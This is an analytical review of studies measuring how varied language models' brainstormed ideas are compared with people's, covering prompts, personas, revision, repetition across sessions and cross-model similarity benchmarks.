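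In the sample of about 1,200 ideas, the collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each came up 30 times, and a bedside caddy came up 25 times. These three products made up 7 per cent of the sample. Such ideas often came early in an answer, which suggested that longer sessions might produce less common ones.

The researchers then ran five sessions with the base prompt and five with the draft-and-revise prompt, each producing around 1,200 ideas. GPT-4 wrote 30 ideas at a time with all the earlier ones in its context, and the researchers measured how similar each new idea was to the closest earlier one. Draft-and-revise did better at first, most clearly between 100 and 500 ideas, but its advantage had disappeared by about 750 ideas.

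That is hard to reconcile with the capture-recapture estimates from the same sessions, which were about 3,700 possible ideas for the base prompt and 4,700 for draft-and-revise. If those estimates were right, about 28 per cent of new ideas would be repeats by the end of a base-prompt session and about 23 per cent by the end of a draft-and-revise session, so draft-and-revise should have kept some advantage. The difference of a thousand ideas probably reflects the early part of the session, so it is poor evidence that revising increases the total number of ideas the model can produce.

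### Fifty students against one session

The main result, 0.243 against 0.377, compares ideas from many people with ideas from one GPT-4 session at a time. The students worked independently, and a random hundred of their ideas contains about two from each student. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that such a pool is probably much more diverse than one person or one brainstorming team could have produced. The study shows that a company would have got more variety from a class of students than from one GPT-4 session with a simple prompt, but it can't show whether GPT-4's ideas are less varied than one person's, because no student wrote a hundred ideas alone.

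One of the 35 strategies drew on 40 sessions of 30 ideas each, combined in groups of four. GPT-4 then picked, merged and altered ideas until each group had ten, which made a pool of a hundred. The pool's mean similarity was 0.393, slightly worse than the base prompt's. But this was a single pool, and GPT-4 may have made it less diverse when choosing what to keep.

Terwiesch and colleagues ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, asking for one idea in each of many separate sessions. These ideas had a mean similarity of 0.548, compared with 0.321 for ideas from GPT-4o's lists of a hundred and 0.227 for the students' ideas. (These figures are converted from the paper's diversity scores, which are 1 minus mean similarity.) The gap between the model and the students was therefore much larger when both worked under the same arrangement. GPT-4o can avoid repeating its earlier ideas only when it writes them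 in a list. Deng and colleagues match people and sessions more closely, with several ideas from each.

### A better prompt or a newer model

The draft-and-revise result has a different weakness, which is that Meincke and colleagues ran this prompt on a newer version of GPT-4 than the one behind most of the ranking. The older version could not hold the prompt and a hundred ideas in its context. The other prompts all scored between 0.348 and 0.432, and draft-and-revise beat the runner-up by more than the runner-up beat the worst prompt. One would expect such a large gap if the change of model affected the score as well as the change of wording.

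To address this problem, the researchers reran the prompts on the older version in pools of 30 ideas, and ran both the base prompt and draft-and-revise on the newer version. However, they don't report mean similarities for these checks. The only results they report with the model held fixed are from the long sessions, where both prompts ran on the newer version and revising lowered the share of repeats by only about two percentage points.

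The 2026 results suggest that the newer model accounts for most of the difference. GPT-4 Turbo, a later release in the same line, reached a mean similarity of 0.244 with a plain list prompt, slightly lower than draft-and-revise had reached in 2024. When Terwiesch and colleagues tried draft-and-revise on GPT-4o, in steps of ten ideas, mean similarity fell only from 0.321 to 0.302, less than a sixth of the difference in the original ranking. The two studies built their pools slightly differently. The later one took a random hundred from 2,000 ideas written in 20 batches, and mixing batches could make a pool more varied, but this can't explain why the same prompt lowered similarity so much less with GPT-4o.

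The runs that Meincke and colleagues left out matter less. In about 15 per cent of draft-and-revise runs, GPT-4 replied that its first ideas were already bold enough and did not revise them. Anyone using the prompt would get some runs like that, so the published score makes the prompt look slightly better than it is. If the missing runs had done no better than the base prompt, including them would have raised the score from 0.255 to about 0.27, which is still far better than the score of any other prompt.

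### Later models on the same task

Terwiesch and colleagues gave the plain list prompt to nine models released between 2023 and early 2025, from three American companies (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) and one Chinese one (DeepSeek). None matched the students' 0.227:

| Model | Release | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.244 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | February 2025 | 0.248 |
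| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.248 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 0.318 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.321 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.415 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.505 |

Terwiesch and colleagues see a loose trend towards more diverse ideas in newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ideas were as diverse as those of GPT-4o, which came out more than a year later. The two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, ranked near opposite ends of the table. A disproportionate number of o3-mini's ideas were desk organizers.

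These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but Deng and colleagues repeated their own experiment on the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, tested 14 models in early 2025 on two standard creativity tests and found no improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months. In one of the tests, the model lists ten words as different from each other as possible, so the test measures the diversity of a very short list. The same model with the same prompt could score anywhere from below the human average to original, so a single list is a poor guide to what a model can do.

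In the 2026 article, Terwiesch and colleagues also test the objection that embeddings measure people's varied wording rather than varied ideas. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 200 student ideas and 200 GPT-4 ideas in the same neutral style, like entries in a product catalogue, without adding or dropping content. The gap between students and GPT-4 shrank from 0.193 to 0.154, so 80 per cent of it remained. For the GPT-4 ideas written with examples in the prompt, 90 per cent of the gap remained. Wording therefore explains some of the gap on this task, but not most of it.

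### Other kinds of problem

Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed ideas from three earlier studies by other teams. People's ideas were more diverse in every comparison, though by very different margins:

| Task | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems for a circular economy | 0.254 | 0.465 (GPT-4, one session), 0.582 (separate sessions) |
| Solutions for a circular economy | 0.382 | 0.562 (GPT-4, one session), 0.596 (separate sessions) |
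| Consequences of an imagined event | 0.112 | 0.270 (GPT-4) |
| New uses for everyday objects | 0.172 | 0.190 (GPT-3) |

Mean similarity, on which the last gap looks negligible, can hide clusters of near-duplicates. Another of their measures is the average length of a link in the shortest network that connects all the ideas in a pool. On that measure people scored 0.371 and GPT-3 scored 0.230, so GPT-3's ideas had much closer neighbours.

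The circular-economy data come from *The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024). The researchers held an online contest for businesses built on reusing and regenerating materials, and compared 54 human entries with solutions from GPT-4. In some conditions GPT-4 answered in separate sessions, and in others it answered repeatedly in one session, with a researcher asking for something different each time. The single session gave more varied ideas, as it did with GPT-4o and the student products.

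The single session also produced more novel solutions than the separate sessions. Evaluators' average novelty scores were 3.51 for the human entries, 3.47 for the single-session solutions and 3.23 for those from separate sessions, according to a summary titled *Boussioux, Lane, Zhang, Jacimovic & Lakhani — The Crowdless Future?* (2026). The human lead over the single session was far smaller than the gap in similarity. An abstract of a working version, in The Living Library's *The Crowdless Future?*, adds that people and GPT-4 covered a similar range of industries, even though the human solutions differed more in meaning. The narrowness of GPT-4's solutions may therefore have come more from what it proposed for each industry than from which industries it considered.

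*Do Large Language Models Produce Diverse Design Concepts?*, by Ma, Grandi and colleagues, compared solutions from GPT-4 and crowd workers to five engineering design problems, including a device for folding towels and a new way to froth milk. The crowd workers had written 100 solutions to each problem in 2019, which the researchers split into two sets of 50. GPT-4 also wrote sets of 50, five solutions at a time with its earlier answers in its context. It produced 4,000 solutions across 16 combinations of settings and prompts. The human sets were more diverse on all four measures. As in the student-product study, the human solutions came from many people and each model set came from one continuing session.

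Ma and colleagues found that prompts using the words "diverse" and "unique" led to lower diversity scores than prompts using "creative" and "novel". This is consistent with the poor results of asking for "diverse and bold" products. In their highest-scoring method, GPT-4 expanded each finished solution with more detail and reasoning. This adds text to existing ideas without asking for different ones, so the higher score may come from the extra wording.

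They also trained a simple classifier to tell GPT-4's solutions from the crowd's. It correctly identified every GPT-4 solution in the test set, but the number of human solutions it identified ranged from 5 out of 20 for travel exercise devices to 16 out of 20 for milk frothers. It was trained on four times as many GPT-4 solutions as human ones, which would have biased it towards labelling solutions as GPT-4's. Even so, the variation suggests that GPT-4's solutions overlap with the crowd's far more on some problems than on others.

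Research ideas show the most extreme repetition. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model generate 4,000 short ideas on each of several topics and discarded any with a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one. Only about 200 per topic (5 per cent) were left. The count had levelled off, so the capture-recapture estimate is also roughly 200, compared with 3,700 for student products. Both studies used a cut-off of 0.8, but proposals on one narrow research topic share much more vocabulary than descriptions of blenders and laundry hampers. The study of research ideas also had no pool of 4,000 human ideas to show how soon researchers would start repeating each other.

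### Whether long lists miss good ideas

A model can easily write thousands of ideas, so the similarity among them might matter less if a long enough list eventually included everything people think of. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance from each of 200 student ideas to the closest GPT-4o idea. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and showed no sign of levelling off. The largest of these distances fell from 0.762 to 0.711.

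They describe this as approaching human-level coverage, which seems generous. A distance of 0.478 is a similarity of 0.522, slightly lower than the 0.55 between a phone-charging wristband and a storage belt, one of the example pairs that Meincke and colleagues published using the same embedding model. If the distance kept falling at the same rate with every tenfold increase in the number of ideas, GPT-4o would need more than ten million ideas before the average student idea had a match at the 0.8 threshold. A better comparison would be how close a second class of students came to the same 200 ideas.

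However, the ideas that GPT-4 missed were not especially good. Purchase intent for a student idea was about 3 percentage points lower for each 0.1 of distance from the nearest GPT-4 idea. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 ideas with the highest purchase intent in the pool of 400. Ratings also varied about as much among GPT-4's ideas as among the students'. If similar ideas were equally valuable, the ratings of GPT-4's ideas would be expected to vary less, although some of the variation is noise because each idea had only about 20 raters.

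The students' ideas were rated more novel on average, at 40.6 per cent against 36.7 per cent for ideas from GPT-4 without examples. But Terwiesch and colleagues found that the students and GPT-4 each had 48 ideas above the median on both novelty and purchase intent.

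## Where a session starts and how it narrows

There are two possible reasons why fifty students would propose more varied products than a language model. The students start with different ideas, while the model may start every session with much the same one. The model may also stay closer to its first idea than a student would. Deng and colleagues separated these explanations by giving people and GPT-4o the same task, set up the same way.

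### Ninety-nine people and ninety-nine sessions

The researchers recruited 121 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked each for ten fitness product ideas, one after another. They excluded anyone who had spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, since those people might have consulted a chatbot, and were left with 99 people. GPT-4o did the same task in 99 sessions. Each request was for one new idea in exactly one sentence, and the model could see the earlier ideas from that session.

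The 990 ideas from people covered all 28 categories in Deng and colleagues' scheme and 208 of the 810 possible combinations. GPT-4o's ideas covered 23 categories and 89 combinations.

GPT-4o sessions open with more similar ideas than people do. In random groups of ten, people's opening ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o sessions. Each idea has three category labels, so ten copies of a single idea would have covered 3. Two people's opening ideas differed on an average of 2.39 of the three labels, compared with 1.55 for two sessions.

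As their lists grew, people added 1.020 new categories per idea and GPT-4o added 1.023. After ten ideas, the average person and the average GPT-4o session had each covered about 12 categories. By this measure, one GPT-4o list was as varied as one person's, which comparisons with a whole class of students could not show. GPT-4o's ideas were less varied overall because its sessions resembled one another.

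The categories are broad, so the match within sessions is only approximate. A session that moved from a kettlebell with sensors to a yoga mat with sensors would gain a category even though the idea barely changed. Another scheme might also give a different balance, because Deng and colleagues fitted theirs to these particular ideas. They added categories, such as outdoor installations and products that express identity, for ideas that did not fit their first draft.

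### Whether earlier ideas hold back later ones

Psychologists call it fixation when early thoughts constrain later ones. People who have just heard the names of several American states find it harder to recall the rest, and students who see other people's drawings before a creative task tend to copy features of them. Deng and colleagues argue that something similar happens in language models, because each token depends on the text before it. If the first idea in a session is a smart device that tracks progress, later ideas are more likely to involve sensors and tracking.

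One measure of fixation is how slowly new categories accumulate. The rate is near 1 for both people and GPT-4o, against a maximum of 3, but chance repeats could explain much of the shortfall. If all categories were equally likely and every idea were an independent draw, the fitted rate would be only about 1.75. It would be lower if some categories were more popular than others, as they surely are.

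A better baseline is a set of ideas that had no predecessors. Ten opening ideas from ten GPT-4o sessions are such a set, and they cover 8.7 categories, compared with about 12 for ten ideas from one session. Having the earlier ideas in view therefore made GPT-4o's ideas more varied overall. This agrees with the student-product experiment, in which Terwiesch and colleagues got much more repetition from separate sessions than from lists. (The same comparison can't be made for people, because ten people's opening ideas come from ten different minds.)

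Early ideas may still make later ones more like them, but in GPT-4o the tendency to avoid repetition outweighs this effect. To measure the effect, researchers would have to replace the early ideas in a session and see how the later ones change. Deng and colleagues did not do this, so their account of how fixation arises in a model is still a hypothesis.

Other papers use "fixation" differently. *IDEAFix* (2026) uses it to describe models that kept returning to familiar solutions. Surprising or negatively framed keywords partly countered this, and encouraging models to think outside the box made ideas more novel, but neither solved the overall problem of similar output. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) uses "design fixation" for similarity between sessions, which it attributes to the model's centralized training data.

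### One pool of knowledge in place of many minds

Deng and colleagues attribute the gap between sessions to the model's pooled training text. People start from different ideas because they know different things, while every session with a model samples from the same distribution.

Pooling cannot be the whole explanation, though. Suppose a model learned exactly how likely each person is to propose each idea, and added these probabilities together:

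P(idea) = Σₖ wₖ P(idea | person k)

Here wₖ is person k's share of the training text. Drawing from this distribution is the same as picking a person with probability wₖ and taking one of that person's ideas. Two fresh sessions would then differ as much as two writers picked this way. The opening ideas clustered more than that, so the model must also produce common ideas more often than they appear in the training text, or draw on only a narrow group of writers when it answers as an assistant. Deng and colleagues suggest one possible cause: people who rate answers during post-training prefer familiar ones. However, they did not vary how the models were trained.

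The experiment shows that GPT-4o's sessions start close together, but not why. A direct test would compare one model trained on everything with many models trained on different parts. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) comes closest. Its experiments took identical copies of a model, in groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16, and fine-tuned each copy on a separate portion of the data. The models then went through ten rounds of retraining on their collective output. Diversity among the models lessened the damage from this retraining. But the experiments measured how well the models predicted text, which is weak evidence of the range of products they would propose.

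### Giving each session a persona

Giving each session a different cue might make the sessions differ more, whatever causes them to start alike. Deng and colleagues tried this with personas, short descriptions of a person whose perspective GPT-4o was told to adopt for all ten ideas.

One set of 99, compiled with ChatGPT's help, contained well-known figures in the fitness business, mostly founders, such as Chip Wilson of Lululemon. The other was drawn at random from a public collection of more than 200,000 invented people. It included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, an award-winning ink chemist and an aunt who composes flamenco music.

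| | Categories | Combinations | Categories in ten opening ideas | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 208 | 14.29 | 1.020 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 23 | 89 | 8.71 | 1.023 |
| GPT-4o, famous founders | 27 | 164 | 12.32 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 27 | 208 | 14.05 | 0.875 |

Ordinary personas brought the total number of combinations up to the human level. In groups of ten sessions, they averaged 57 combinations, slightly fewer than the 59 for people. Deng and colleagues report significance tests on such groups, but these are hard to interpret because the groups overlap and drawing more of them would make almost any difference significant. The tests on new categories per idea don't have this problem, since they compare individual people and sessions.

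The two sets of personas in the table differed in range as well as in fame. The founders almost all worked in or around fitness, while the ordinary personas came from all walks of life. The table therefore doesn't show that famous personas are worse than unknown ones, and a hundred celebrities from a hundred fields might do as well as the ordinary personas. The result also explains why telling GPT-4 to be Steve Jobs had so little effect on student products, because using the same persona every time does nothing to make the sessions differ from each other.

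With ordinary personas, new categories accumulated at 0.875 per idea, significantly more slowly than without a persona. Deng and colleagues interpret this as increased fixation. A simpler explanation is that the persona stays in the context throughout the session and narrows every idea directly, whether or not early ideas influence later ones. Either way, each session produces a slightly narrower range of ideas, and the pool across sessions is more diverse because those ranges differ.

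Terwiesch and colleagues found a similar benefit with student products. They had GPT-4o write lists of a hundred ideas in 20 sessions and added a different kind of cue to the prompt in each condition. Random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, lowered mean similarity from 0.321 to 0.243, close to the students' 0.227. Random design constraints, such as requiring the product to fold flat to fit in an envelope, lowered it to 0.265. Random Shakespeare sonnets had almost no effect, at 0.314, so the cue probably has to be relevant to the task. More eccentric personas and constraints, including Martians, moved the ideas further from human ones but left them heavily clustered.

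An eccentric persona is useful only if it differs from the others in the set. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) computed embeddings of persona descriptions and used them to build widely spread sets. One method selects personas from an existing collection so that the two closest are as far apart as possible. Another has a language model rewrite personas repeatedly and keeps the versions that lie far from their nearest neighbours.

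They tested the sets on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. On a task asking for unusual uses for everyday objects, the rewritten personas made the answers 78.8 per cent more diverse than a prompt with no persona did, and 98.5 per cent of the answers were still valid. On a collection of open-ended requests, the answers were nearly twice as far apart as those from random personas. Embeddings capture style as well as meaning, so some of these gains may come from the personas' different ways of talking.

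Longer persona descriptions seem to add little. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) found that personas made the wording of the output more varied, especially with larger models, but that detailed personas did hardly better than coarse ones. The study measured vocabulary and repetition but not how varied the ideas were.

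Personas have also failed to produce human-like variety. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used an experiment in which people chose the colour they most associated with a word, then chose again later. The same person's two choices tended to be more alike than choices by different people. The researchers simulated 150 people in each of ten small open models, giving each person a race, gender, home town, age and occupation, and asked each for two colours per word. No model matched the human pattern, with personas or with higher temperatures. These models had seven billion parameters and are now outdated. Demographic labels may also be weaker cues for colours than hobbies and professions are for products.

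### Drafting and revising

In their second experiment, Deng and colleagues tested the draft-and-revise prompt as a remedy for fixation. They expected it to work because short titles leave less earlier text to influence the next idea, and because an instruction to make the ideas different should push the model away from its usual answers.

When GPT-4o drafted, revised and described ten ideas in one response, new categories accumulated at 1.354 per idea, up from 1.023. With ordinary personas, the rate rose from 0.875 to 1.067.

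A new group of people followed a similar procedure, writing ten short summaries on one page and then revising them. Exclusions left 83 people, so Deng and colleagues cut the other conditions to 83 as well. Revising did not significantly change the people's rate, which was 1.035, compared with 1.020 in the first experiment. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because people find it hard to suppress a thought on purpose, as when they are told not to think of a white bear. But the survey also let people keep an idea that already felt unique and just add detail, so some may have revised very little.

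GPT-4o's list in this experiment differed from its earlier lists in more than the revising. It produced the ten ideas together, whereas in the first experiment it had produced them one at a time. As a check, Deng and colleagues took the finished ideas from the first experiment and had GPT-4o revise those. The table gives the number of combinations covered by 830 ideas in each condition:

| | One idea at a time | Drafted and revised in one batch | One at a time, then revised |
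|---|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 | not tested |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 85 | 152 | 103 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 190 | 240 | 203 |

GPT-4o's 240 combinations were 22 per cent above the human total. Deng and colleagues say they know of no earlier case in which a model's ideas were more diverse than people's. When they kept the original sequence, only about a quarter of the gain from revising remained, with or without personas, and GPT-4o's lead over people shrank to seven combinations. The rate of new categories also rose less, reaching 1.105 without a persona, and with one the change was no longer significant.

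The larger gain may still be real. If short titles work by leaving less text to influence later ideas, then revising ten finished sentences should help less, because the earlier sentences have already influenced the later ones. Testing a batch of ten ideas with no revising would settle this, but neither study did so. The prompt that combined personas with revising also told GPT-4o to think about what the persona would value and how that person would change each idea, so it included instructions beyond the two remedies tested separately.

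Asking for bolder ideas is probably not the useful part of the draft-and-revise prompt. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o make each of a hundred product ideas bolder, twice, working on one idea at a time. The resulting ideas had a mean similarity of 0.425, well above the 0.321 of a plain list, and many of the products now included a scent. The draft-and-revise prompt, unlike this procedure, asks the model to compare the ideas with each other. But with the same model, that prompt helped only slightly on student products, so its large effect on fitness products may not carry over to other tasks.

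Deng and colleagues did not have anyone rate the quality of the ideas, so it is unclear whether the best idea in the combined condition was better than the best from a plain prompt. Some of the 240 combinations could be products that nobody would buy.

### The same experiments on newer models

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same prompts and personas, showed the same broad pattern:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
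|---|---|---|---|
| **Combinations** | | | |
| No persona | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| **Categories in ten opening ideas** | | | |
| No persona | 8.71 | 9.14 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary personas | 14.05 | 14.11 | 13.05 |
| Draft-and-revise | 9.28 | 7.11 | 8.25 |
| **New categories per idea** | | | |
| No persona | 1.023 | 0.895 | 0.992 |
| Ordinary personas | 0.875 | 0.680 | 0.816 |
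| Draft-and-revise | 1.354 | 1.204 | 1.410 |

With personas and revision together, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 274 combinations and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 263, both more than the 208 that 99 people produced. The order of ideas matters here too, because these totals come from lists written in one batch.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception to the finding that models match people within a session. When prompted without a persona, it added new categories to its lists significantly more slowly than people did, so part of its gap with people arose within sessions.

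The advantage of ordinary personas over founders also shrank with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets gave equally varied opening ideas and slowed the growth of new categories equally. Ordinary personas still produced 198 combinations to the founders' 172, but the difference was not significant in a test that reshuffled whole sessions between the two sets. Deng and colleagues speculate that newer models follow persona instructions more closely, which would make each founder's sessions more distinct.

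Revising affects the start of a session as well as its course, although the theory suggests that personas would help with the first and revising with the second. Revising almost doubled the variety of GPT-5.6 Sol's opening ideas and reduced that of Gemini's. It can change the opening idea because the model revises the whole list, including the idea in first place, with all ten titles in view.

GPT-5.6 Sol differs most from GPT-4o in where it starts when given no persona. Ten of its opening ideas from separate sessions covered only 4.2 categories on average, compared with 3 for ten identical ideas. Yet within a session it added new categories almost as quickly as GPT-4o, so a reader could not detect the problem from a single list. Deng and colleagues suggest that recent post-training, which emphasizes reliability and following instructions, may have concentrated the model on fewer starting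 points. Pooled knowledge alone could not explain the change, since GPT-4o also learned from pooled knowledge.

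## The same prompt asked many times, of one model and of many

Ten separate GPT-5.6 Sol sessions began with much the same idea for a fitness product. To find out how common this is, researchers send a model the same prompt in many separate sessions. No session has access to another's answers, so any similarity must come from the starting point they share. Sending the prompt to many models also shows how similar different models' answers are.

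### Fifty answers to each of a hundred requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, ran this experiment on requests from real users. They used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 requests that allow many good answers from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 58 per cent of these were for creative content and 15 per cent for brainstorming. Using a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, they then collected 50 answers to each of 100 of these requests from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail.

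Each pool held 50 answers from one model to one request. The average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers in a pool was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of the pools and above 0.9 in 44 per cent. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that this baseline is far too easy to beat. One request is for a short introduction to an invented religion, and another is for an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Answers to these two share no topic, vocabulary or format, so answers to a single request would look similar by comparison even if people had written them.

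Their stricter baseline uses pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. They found these pairs in two ways, using answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. For 50 requests, they grouped the answers by their embeddings and took pairs from different groups. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72, and 32 per cent scored above 0.8. For each of 15 requests, they had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers and label the main idea of each one. Pairs with different labels had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20 per cent scored above 0.8.

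A score of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. However, the stricter baseline doesn't explain all of the similarity. In the original paper, 61.2 per cent of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this figure with the share among pairs expressing different ideas, and it is 1.9 or 3.1 times as high, depending on the method.

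This ratio is approximate. The 61.2 per cent comes from a run with min-p sampling, a method intended to increase diversity, so ordinary settings would probably give a higher ratio. It is also unclear what the figure counts. Jiang and colleagues call it a share of pairs, but they say the run used the same setup as the main experiment, for which they reported shares of whole pools.

The pools with an average above 0.9 are better evidence of repetition. If two different ideas typically score 0.7 and no pair can score above 1, at most a third of the pairs in such a pool can express different ideas. At least two-thirds of the 50 answers would therefore share one idea. The typical score varies between requests, so this limit won't hold for every pool, but it suggests that severe repetition was common.

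Newer models still seem to give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model.

### Metaphors about time

In one example from *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted 50 answers from each model in two dimensions and described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

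Such a plot discards most of the information in the embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues made similar plots from their own data, two dimensions captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation. Clustering algorithms applied to fuller versions of the embeddings found from 4 to 52 clusters, depending on the topic and the algorithm.

Labels of what each answer compared time to are easier to interpret. In the 750 new answers, a river appeared in 80.5 per cent, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. Some answers contained several metaphors. Another 23 comparisons appeared fewer than seven times each. In the answers from the original 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, and the answers were even more concentrated on a single idea than it suggested.

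The other comparisons are also rarer than they appear. In the new data, 132 answers, mostly from five of the models, offered several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers with more than one. Of the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85.1 per cent chose the river. Still, the answers with several metaphors show that the models can produce alternatives without special training, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues think a change of prompt could help.

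Time was also a favourable example for the original argument because each model's answers were more similar on time than on any of the other 11 topics, which included love, food and the internet.

### How far models agree with each other

Jiang and colleagues also compared different models' answers to the same request. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. It was 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

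The stricter baseline matters even more here because its median of 0.70 to 0.72 came from pools that mixed 43 models, so most of the pairs compared were probably from different models. Two models could therefore have an average similarity of 0.71 and still give different ideas most of the time, but at 0.82 their ideas probably overlap a good deal.

Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked for a motto for a page about success, wealth and self-help, two Alibaba models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Two models from one company may share much of their training, so this match is weak evidence about the industry. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, also shared phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" in their descriptions of an iPhone case, although the request had mentioned bold designs.

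Another test pooled all 1,250 answers to a request and took the 50 most alike, which came from about eight models on average. All 50 would come from one model if each model had its own distinct ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for 25 independent writers.

A model can repeat itself without resembling other models. Bhat and colleagues collected ten answers from each of 16 models to marketing briefs for 100 brands. Mistral Large's answers were similar to one another but consistently very different from the other models' answers, so adding it to a set of models would probably widen the range of campaigns. Models agreed less with one another when the brief asked for "wild ideas" than when it asked for ordinary ones.

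### Counting answers that are worth reading

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as equivalent if a user who has seen one would not benefit from seeing the other, instead of using a similarity threshold. For example, a story retold with new character names does not count as a new story.

The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a classifier on 1,000 of the pairs and tested it on the rest, where its output matched their labels 79 per cent of the time. Language models wrote the answers, although Schaeffer and colleagues describe them as human-written. To score a model, the software goes through ten answers in order. It compares each answer with a random member of every group found so far, and starts a new group if none match. The score is the final number of groups.

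The classifier's errors probably make varied models look less varied than they are, because later answers go through more comparisons, each of which could produce a false match. If the classifier wrongly matched one in ten pairs of different answers, a model that gave ten different answers would score only about 7.

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts. They took 1,000 of these from WildChat and wrote the other 100 themselves, including requests to roll an imaginary die, name an African capital and tell a riddle. They also calculated a utility score that accounts for quality:

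utility = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, as estimated by a reward model, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The user's patience, p, is the chance of asking for another answer after each one, which the researchers set at 0.8. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
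|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.94 | 2.50 |

The numbers before "B" in the names of the Gemma and Llama models give their size in billions of parameters. Smaller models usually gave more varied answers, but the 405-billion Llama model, the largest, was more varied than the 70-billion one, and GPT-4o was slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini. The Llama models also come from different releases, so they differ in more than size. Some of the variety was not useful. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers of all 20 models, but its utility was lower than that of the 405-billion model. Gemma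 2 2B is better evidence in favor of small models, because it had the highest utility of all.

The absolute counts are uncertain because NoveltyBench's *Leaderboard* gives figures exactly one higher than the paper's for the same models. GPT-4o, for example, has 3.88 on the leaderboard and 2.88 in the paper. The differences between models are the same in both.

NoveltyBench provides little data on newer models. Its leaderboard entries for these models date from March 2025. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) collects scores from several creativity benchmarks, but has no NoveltyBench score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6.

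### One-word answers from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used a much simpler test. It gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt eight times, each time in a new session, between July and early October 2026. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and came from more than twenty developers. Because the answers are single words, software can match them exactly, without embeddings or a model as judge.

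In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80 per cent of the answers. "Sahara" made up 99 per cent of the answers for deserts, "oak" 95 per cent for trees, and "hammer" 95 per cent for tools. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58 per cent. Answers were least concentrated for virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up 23 per cent. When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity".

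Models that avoided the favourite often agreed on the second choice. Mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup, and Tesla 95 per cent of the inventors other than Edison. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 44 per cent of the answers were durian and 34 per cent rambutan.

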